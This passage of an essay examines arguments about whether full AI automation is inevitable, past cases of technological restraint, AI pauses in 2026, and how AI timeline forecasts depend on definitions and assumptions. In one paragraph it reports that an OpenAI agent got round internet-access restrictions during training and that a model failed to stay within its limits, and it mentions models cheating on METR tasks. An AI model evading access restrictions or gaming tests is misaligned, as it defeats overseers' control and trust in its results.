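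Grace has collected a longer list of cases. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about half a million people a year worldwide. Biologists agreed to a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, then resumed them under safety rules. Grace finds human genetic modification especially striking because it could make a country more competitive, yet hardly anyone pursues it, even though countries have not explicitly coordinated to hold it back. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. AI Impacts, which Grace co-founded, has since studied what it calls resisted technological temptations, in which people declined a technology despite strong incentives to adopt it.

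These cases differ in what restraint achieved:

| Technology | What restraint changed | Has the technology arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power** | How much of it some countries use | Yes |
| **Nuclear weapons** | How many countries have them, and how many warheads | Yes |
| **Recombinant DNA** | The timing and safety of some experiments | Yes |
| **Strep A vaccines** | Decades of lost research | Not in general use |
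| **Human cloning** | No confirmed births so far | No |

Restraint has most often changed when, where and how people used a technology, and has rarely prevented its development altogether. This gives some support to Barnett and colleagues, although a technology that nobody developed is also much less likely to appear on any list of examples.

They also cite three failed attempts at restraint. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In all three cases, the authorities were trying to stop people from copying something that already existed. Preventing a technology from being developed in the first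 place may be easier when it takes an enormous data centre, which is hard to hide. But a trained AI model is a set of files, and once somebody has published or stolen it, it would probably spread as the encryption software did.

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that Barnett and colleagues change their claim partway through. They begin by saying that inventions appear almost spontaneously when the prerequisites exist, but end by applying this only to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago also argues that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can call a technology's advantages decisive if people develop it and not decisive if they don't.

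The objection is a good one, but it doesn't defeat the claim. Someone could test the claim by listing the technologies that seemed in 1975 to offer a fast and decisive advantage, before checking which ones people went on to develop. Whoever draws up the list would need to know as little as possible about the results. Barnett and colleagues mostly list failures of restraint and Grace lists successes, so we can't tell from either list how often restraint works.

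Drago's strongest example is renewable energy. For a long time it couldn't compete with fossil fuels, but governments subsidised it and engineers improved it until it could. Drago says it now supplies close to half of the world's electricity, but the true share is about a third. Still, the example shows that a technology can be irreplaceable in one decade and have a good substitute a few decades later because people set out to make one. This is *differential technological development*, in which people try to speed up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car.

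Dafoe considers the idea important but doubts it is easy to act on. Someone has to identify two workable paths before the market notices them, and then predict which would have better consequences. With energy, the harm from the existing path was visible for decades while engineers improved the alternative. People who want an alternative to AI agents may have much less time.

Drago also points out that AI itself benefited from decisions that didn't maximise anyone's profits. Google published the design behind modern language models, and donors promised OpenAI a billion dollars when it was a non-profit. He thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. Barnett and colleagues would presumably disagree, because they estimate that the computing power needed for GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. If they are right, generous donors could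 not have brought GPT-4 forward by much. But the 2020 date also depended on people's goals. Suitable chips were so good by then partly because millions of people had been buying graphics cards to play games.

### What exactly is supposed to arrive?

Many disagreements about inevitability depend on how people describe the technology, as does the question of whether photographers lost an option when laboratories stopped processing Kodachrome. "Machines that do cognitive work" already exist, and a pocket calculator is one. "Agents that can do any job without supervision" is much narrower. "Agents that have replaced nearly all workers" is narrower still, because employers, customers and legislators would also have to choose the agents over people.

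A narrow description can't be more likely to come true than a broad one that includes it, so good evidence for the broad claim may barely support the narrow one. If we reran history, we would probably get some machines that calculate, because so many people have sums to do. It doesn't follow that we would get large language models owned by a handful of companies, let alone an economy with no human workers. Barnett and colleagues say that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies", but their essay is about the difference between tools and agents, which is too large for the two to count as roughly the same.

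They do have a separate argument for agents, using the example of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner or robotic arm helps the person using it, but someone must still be in the room. A company could build a thousand autonomous robots to clean a thousand rooms at once without human labour. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

Suppose a hotel cleaner with good tools earns £15 an hour and cleans three rooms in that time, so each room costs £5. If a robot cleans a room equally well for £2, a hotel that wants only clean rooms will buy the robot. A care home might decide differently, because its cleaners also talk to the residents and notice when one of them is ill. Barnett and colleagues can answer that a better robot could do those things too. But some residents may want a person to talk to, and for them even a perfect robot would be a poor substitute.

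Competitive pressure to automate also varies between jobs. If the government taxed the robot at £4 a room, the cleaner would be cheaper, and no foreign company could undercut the hotel by cleaning its rooms abroad. An accountancy firm that faced a similar tax could lose clients to a firm in another country. The tax on the robot might only delay automation, however. If the robot's cost before tax fell to 50p a room, it would be cheaper than the cleaner even with the tax.

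Drago hopes that the market will provide an alternative to full automation. He expects people to pay for AI that keeps them employable, much as the makers of weight-loss drugs profit from fast food. He wants developers to start now, while ordinary workers still have money to spend. But employers usually decide whether to hire a person or buy an agent, and a worker's willingness to pay for better tools won't help if an agent can do the whole job for less. Unions, consumers and governments could change the employer's decision, but then the alternative would depend in large part on politics.

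Other critics accept that automation is coming but deny that this determines who will benefit from it. The order in which inventions have to arrive doesn't determine whether the machines will belong to a few investors or to everyone.

### Pauses in 2026

Events this year give some evidence on the third and fourth premises. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing AI if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Dafoe's theory predicts, because the company made its restraint depend on what its rivals were doing.

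But companies have since stopped some of their work while their rivals continued. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) says the company paused one kind of training for two weeks over the summer and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training of its most capable models, as well as testing and running them with tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) adds that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

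These decisions affected the pace of work at OpenAI. They may also affect the direction of development, if the company spends the time making agents that do only what people have authorised. They are weak evidence about whether advanced AI will arrive, because OpenAI intends to keep building it and not every company stopped. Two days after the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced its own new leading model (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026).

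Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (September 2026). A company can invite evaluators in without anyone else's agreement. The other two steps would reduce competitive pressure, but they need agreement from people who may not want to give it.

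The US president is one of them. Donald Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, September 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). He has since signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies, and Jay Clayton would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, October 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*). Neither the accord nor the force commits the United States to building less.

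The president's refusal makes the fourth premise more likely to hold for now, because few people are better placed to restrain American companies. But it is a poor argument for determinism. If AI will keep advancing because a president has decided not to slow it down, its pace depends partly on that decision, which he or a successor could reverse. The technology researcher danah boyd (2024) takes a better approach in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*. She asks which futures an event has made easier or harder to reach, whereas determinists claim that one event must follow from another. By her test, this year's pauses have made a later agreement on pacing somewhat easier to imagine, while the president's position has made one harder to reach soon.

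### From "inevitable" to "desirable"

Barnett and colleagues finish by arguing that full automation is desirable and that people should therefore try to bring it about sooner, and they invite software engineers to apply for jobs. They write that "we should be glad," and they expect great material abundance, cures that let billions of people live much longer, and perhaps an end to chronic pain.

Drago finds the invitation revealing because people who really thought a cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. He compares Barnett and colleagues to Karl Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to help start one. This is a little unfair, since a person can consistently work to hasten something that would have happened anyway. But if a startup's engineers can bring automation forward, engineers who refuse to work on it can help delay it.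 So Barnett and colleagues can't recruit people to hasten automation and then reject a proposed delay on the grounds that the date is fixed.

The fact that an outcome is inevitable doesn't show whether it is good or bad. Death is inevitable, and people still try to delay it. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that full automation is inevitable, people can still care about when it comes, how safe it is and who owns the machines, because its inevitability doesn't settle those questions. Bostrom similarly warns against assuming that growth in technological capability is progress.

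An argument for haste has to compare an earlier arrival with a later one. Suppose that a delay of d years costs people B in lost benefits each year, but lowers the probability of a catastrophe by r, and that the catastrophe would cost L. The delay is worth having if

r × L > d × B

If a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as losing one year of the benefits, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks delay wouldn't make AI any safer will put that reduction at zero and prefer to hurry. Waiting could also do great harm, since about 60 million people die every year and earlier cures might have saved some of them.

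Barnett and colleagues don't make this comparison. They say that the benefits of automating every job will probably far exceed the costs, but that could be true whether the automation happens in ten years or in fifty. To show that sooner is better, they would have to say what people could do with the extra forty years and why that wouldn't justify the wait.

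## What this means for forecasts of AI

Whether full automation is ten years away or fifty depends partly on what counts as full automation. Anyone who forecasts AI has to choose a target, which means deciding which tasks matter, how well a machine must do them, and whether it also has to be cheaper than a person. Two forecasters who seem to disagree about a date may have different targets in mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises the question of targets with the heading "Time Until What?" in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

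### Every task and every occupation

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, January 2024) reports the results. Two of its questions asked when certain milestones would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the technology. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when the same is true of every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

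An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are almost seventy years apart, but they mention two differences between the questions. People were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption when they answered the question about tasks, but not when they answered the one about occupations. Before answering the question about occupations, people also had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who has just imagined a robot surgeon may apply a stricter standard than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

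Even when the target was fixed, forecasts varied with the form of the question. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which machine intelligence would have a given probability of arriving, and asked others for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. The 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

The gap persisted in another round of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and released in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of automating all occupations by 2098. Both dates are earlier than before, but they are still 56 years apart, so a journalist can accurately report that AI researchers expect machines to match us in the 2040s or in the 2090s, depending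 on the question cited.

Other forecasters use other thresholds. Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, has two questions about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the median from a survey for 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios and forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander gives his odds in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

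| Forecast | What has to happen | 50 per cent date |
|---|---|---|
| **Metaculus, weakly general AI** | One system passes a Turing test, does well on two written tests and learns an old Atari game | August 2028 |
| **AI Futures Project survey** | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| **Metaculus, general AI** | One system passes a harder Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
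| **Astral Codex Ten** | AI is intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| **AI Impacts, all tasks** | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| **Forecasting Research Institute, experts** | AI beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| **AI Impacts, all occupations** | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

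Differing definitions explain some of the differences between the dates in the table, but not all, because the dates come from different people at different times. The two Metaculus dates, from a list of July 2026, are four years apart, partly because the definition for the later one requires a robot that can assemble a model car. A law firm has no use for such a robot and might find the earlier date more relevant, while a manufacturer might find even the later definition too easy to meet.

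The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is also conditional. The experts' median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, and 2050 is their median date if that happens. They therefore gave AGI roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rather than an even chance.

Asking what a panel will agree on can also mislead. After criticism, the institute reworded one result in *Introducing LEAP* to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panelists to judge in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. That is different from a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, because an expert could give that answer while being certain that most of the panel would choose another scenario.

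Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, in which 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists. The definition required only that a system perform at the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The sample is small, but the result suggests that more evidence about AI systems will not by itself bring forecasters closer to agreeing on a date for AGI.

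### What has to continue

Many forecasters extend a trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows how much the answer can depend on where the trend begins. METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Starting from there, the three rates give:

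| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after two years | Reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Since 2024** | 89 days | 1,570 hours | February 2027 |
| **Since 2023** | 131 days | 254 hours | August 2027 |
| **Since 2019** | About 196 days | 71 hours | July 2028 |

At 40 hours a week, the two-year figures range from less than two weeks of work to about nine months. METR later corrected its model, lowering recent values by up to 20 per cent. At these rates, the correction would delay the dates in the last column by only one or two months, so it matters far less than the choice of starting year.

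To choose a rate, a forecaster needs a view about why growth sped up. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for succeeding, is probably part of the reason. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this has worked well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. The 89-day rate may be the better guide if the method still has a lot of room for improvement, while the slower rates may be better if it produced a burst of easy gains.

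METR's latest tests give some support to both views. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

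Anyone who extends a trend also assumes that people will keep supplying the inputs that produced it. If a company that triples its training budget every year now spends $1 billion, it would spend $243 billion a year five years from now, and at some point its investors will refuse to fund further increases. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would slow AI progress unless AI does enough of the research to compensate.

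There is now some evidence that AI might be speeding up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

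Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also thought the earlier period might have been unusually slow. Still, the report is a good reason to take the faster rates seriously. It doesn't show that the trend is independent of people's goals, since Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants.

The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts show how quickly such judgements can change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5. He had also cut the horizon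 he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent success, from three years to one. With steady doubling every four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by more than six months without any AI system becoming more capable.

By August, the group was less sure that the time horizon could provide a threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In addition to the time horizon, they began to use AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate the date.

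In November, METR's findings at Anthropic led the group to move its forecast much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 a little below 50 per cent.

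The new forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Anyone who repeats it without that phrase has made a stronger claim. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that companies keep up their present effort, a 0.8 chance of success if they do, and a 0.2 chance if they don't. The overall chance is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

and not 0.8. If the chance that the effort continues were only 0.5, the overall figure would be 0.5. Two people could therefore agree completely about what AI researchers can achieve and still give different dates, because they disagree about politics or investors. After the pauses of 2026, a longer slowdown is a real enough possibility to affect the total.

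If a slowdown comes, it will be harder to tell whether the conditional forecast was right, because a late arrival won't show that the forecast was wrong.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The tutorial *Performative prediction* (2024) distinguishes prediction in society from prediction in physics, using elections and eclipses as examples. A pollster's forecast may change the result of an election, because some voters want to join the winning side and others stay at home when the result looks certain, whereas an astronomer's prediction has no effect on an eclipse. In the 1950s Herbert Simon studied whether a pollster could allow for voters' reactions and still publish an accurate forecast.

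*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" when it supports decisions that influence the outcome being predicted. In one of its examples, a bank decides that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A forecast can therefore be accurate partly because people acted on it. A forecast is stable, meaning that the results give no reason to revise it, if the published probability equals the event's probability once people have read the forecast. Suppose investors will fund a new kind of AI only if forecasters give it at least a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and that its chance is 70 per cent with the money and 10 per cent without. Forecasts of 70 per cent and 10 per cent would then both be accurate, since investors would fund the AI after the first but not after the second.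 Forecasters can't use evidence about the technology to choose between the two, and their choice affects whether the AI succeeds.

Warnings can instead make an outcome less likely. Suppose that the more likely a dangerous system seems, the more governments restrict it, so that g(f) = 0.8 − 0.6f. A forecaster who publishes 80 per cent will reduce the real chance to 32 per cent, and only a forecast of 50 per cent is stable. Someone who publishes an alarming forecast may be hoping for this effect. Lifland and colleagues said their August forecast was late partly because they had been writing a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A* and a post about domestic regulation. If politicians respond to a forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027 by slowing the companies down, it would be a mistake to count that forecast among the AI industry's failed predictions.

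Moore's law is a well-known example of a forecast that became a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for a decade, and in 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. From the early 1990s the American chip industry published roadmaps that set target sizes for the parts of a chip, year by year. Making a new generation of chips takes new lenses, chemicals and machines from many companies, none of which wants to be ready years before the others. The roadmaps gave them a common date. Moore came to describe the law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep up with the predicted pace would fall behind its competitors.

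Belief alone could not have sustained Moore's law. Companies also wanted processors to run at ever higher clock speeds, but in the mid-2000s the chips became too hot and speeds nearly stopped rising. Chip density kept doubling, but *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each doubling takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A graph of density shows a steady trend throughout, but not the growing effort needed to sustain it.

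Donald MacKenzie, the historian of missile accuracy, later found similar effects in finance. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises his three kinds of performativity. In the weakest, people use a model. In the next, using it changes what they do. In the strongest, their behaviour makes the world more like the model, as when traders who relied on a formula for option prices moved actual prices closer to the formula's. Moore's law seems to be of the third kind. It is hard to judge how far forecasts of AI are too, because investors also respond to the systems themselves.

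OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a goal as much as a forecast. If work falls behind, a forecaster would move the date, but a manager might buy more computers or reassign people from other projects to meet it. The target is still some evidence about what will happen, since OpenAI can see its unreleased models and is spending its own money. But the company also gains from sounding confident, and its target is not independent of Kokotajlo's forecast, since OpenAI's plans or announcements have influenced him.

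OpenAI has also judged its own success. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached this goal by its own measurements. The intern works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) notes that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Interns do need supervision, so the claim may be fair. But "automated researcher" is vague enough that whoever sets the final standard in 2028 could move the date by a year or more.

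### From capability to use

A forecast of what AI can do does not establish when people will use it. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, even if its capabilities improve quickly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: progress in AI methods, the development of products, the decision to use a product, and its spread through society.

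Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electric power. At first their owners replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else where it was. Productivity rose only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work to suit. Narayanan and Kapoor also think tests of AI exaggerate how near such changes are. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations and regulators to move slowly where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

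The evidence from ordinary workplaces mostly fits this view. The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* reports on a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In 75 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but most used it for only a few tasks. Workers' estimates of the time they saved implied a productivity gain of about 5 per cent. Fewer health workers used AI for diagnosis and treatment than many experts had predicted, while people who repair machines used it more than expected, to look up tools and methods.

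A similar gap may exist inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's charts suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent success in the company's own work also grew more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply. Naam acknowledges that Anthropic has not released comparable data, so the comparison excludes the company where METR found the acceleration.

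The first argument against Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI is already spreading quickly. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and says AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. A worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, without waiting for a factory to be rebuilt. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own adoption by learning a firm's procedures or redesigning them, which an electric motor could not do.

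Another objection is that AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and offers a large competitive advantage. Some staff at leading companies already delegate all their coding to AI. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance a very long way before most offices adopt it. Some dangers also don't depend on wide adoption, since a single system that is misused or out of control could do a lot of damage.

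So the "normal technology" view seems strongest for ordinary jobs and weakest for AI research. Even someone who expects rapid progress can accept a long delay before most people's work changes. Alexander, who gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2034, defines the *diffusion gap* as the time between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it is under ten. If the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, his figures imply that AI has at least a

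0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19

chance of doing half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2037. The first product covers AGI by 2027 and a gap of under ten years, and the second covers AGI between 2027 and 2034 and a gap of under three. A few other combinations would raise the total, but probably to no more than about 0.27. The chance he gives to the capability by then is over 0.5.

People seem to make this distinction without help. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, surveyed US adults and Anthropic staff. Among the adults, 39 per cent thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 per cent of US workers thought it would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work. Among Anthropic staff, the figures were 91 per cent and over half.

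Wide use would still not show that people were better off. The researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey expected machine intelligence sooner than earlier respondents did, but their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. They also disagreed about whether faster development would be better. Portfolio reports that 34 per cent would be most optimistic about the next five years if development were faster, 29 per cent if it kept its current pace and 34 per cent if it were slower.

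### What if the trend is enough?

A strong objection to this analysis is that it is unnecessary, because people who simply extended the trend have usually done better than people who thought of reasons it would stop. Participants in the AI Futures Project's survey were roughly right about benchmark scores in 2025 and underestimated revenue growth. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts surveys fell from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, even METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

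Sceptics who have bet against progress on benchmarks for five years should probably stop. But we can tell that the successful trend forecasts succeeded only because they named a measure and a date. They give much less support to predictions about AGI, jobs or human welfare, for which nobody has a comparable series of measurements. Enthusiasts can also be wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. When Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its numerical predictions for 2025, they found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent.

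Trends can also last for decades and then end because people want something else. The Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s carried passengers at about 330 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 950. Another 22 years of growth at the same rate would have brought airliners to around 2,700. Concorde came close, carrying passengers at more than 2,100 from 1976. But it burned a lot of fuel, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Concorde retired in 2003, and today's airliners are no faster than the 707. Anyone who extended the trend in 1958 would have been relying on an excellent record, with no warning that the growth would stop.

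Asking what sustains a trend can also lead to an earlier forecast. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models and asked how much of the research was being done by AI. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier because they had learned more about the cause of the trend.

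### "AI will be far more advanced by 2028"

This sentence could hardly turn out false, because some score will have risen by 2028 and whoever said it can point to that one. Other claims are more precise. One tentative extrapolation, that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, has a threshold and a date but no probability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites two forecasts with all three. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast would be easier to check if he had specified who decides whether the successor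 counts and how government intervention would affect the probability.

The time horizon is a reasonable measure for a rewritten version, because METR publishes its method and now has longer tasks. A threshold of 160 hours is about a month of full-time work. All three doubling rates reach it by July 2028. So does the slowest rate if it starts from the 11.3 hours METR estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, with cheating counted as failure. That leaves a few months to spare. A defensible forecast would be:

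> By 31 December 2028, METR will have published a central estimate of at least 160 hours for some AI model's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks, counting cheating as failure. The probability is 90 per cent if the leading companies pause training of more capable models for no more than six months in total, and 50 per cent if they pause for longer. The chance that they pause for no more than six months is 80 per cent, so the overall probability is 82 per cent. The forecast is void if METR stops publishing time horizons.

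The total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The three inputs are judgements, and a reader can replace any of them. The 90 per cent is not higher because growth could slow below its long-run rate, or METR might be unable to measure such long tasks reliably. The 50 per cent is fairly high because a long halt might begin only after a model had passed the threshold. Someone who expects a treaty next year could lower the 80 per cent to 40 and get 0.66 without changing any opinion about the technology.

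The forecast covers only software tasks that a computer can score, so it gives no probability that a firm will trust the model with a month of unsupervised work, or that anyone's life will be better for it. The forecast will be wrong if METR's highest estimate at the end of 2028 is 120 hours, even if everyone agrees that AI is far more advanced.
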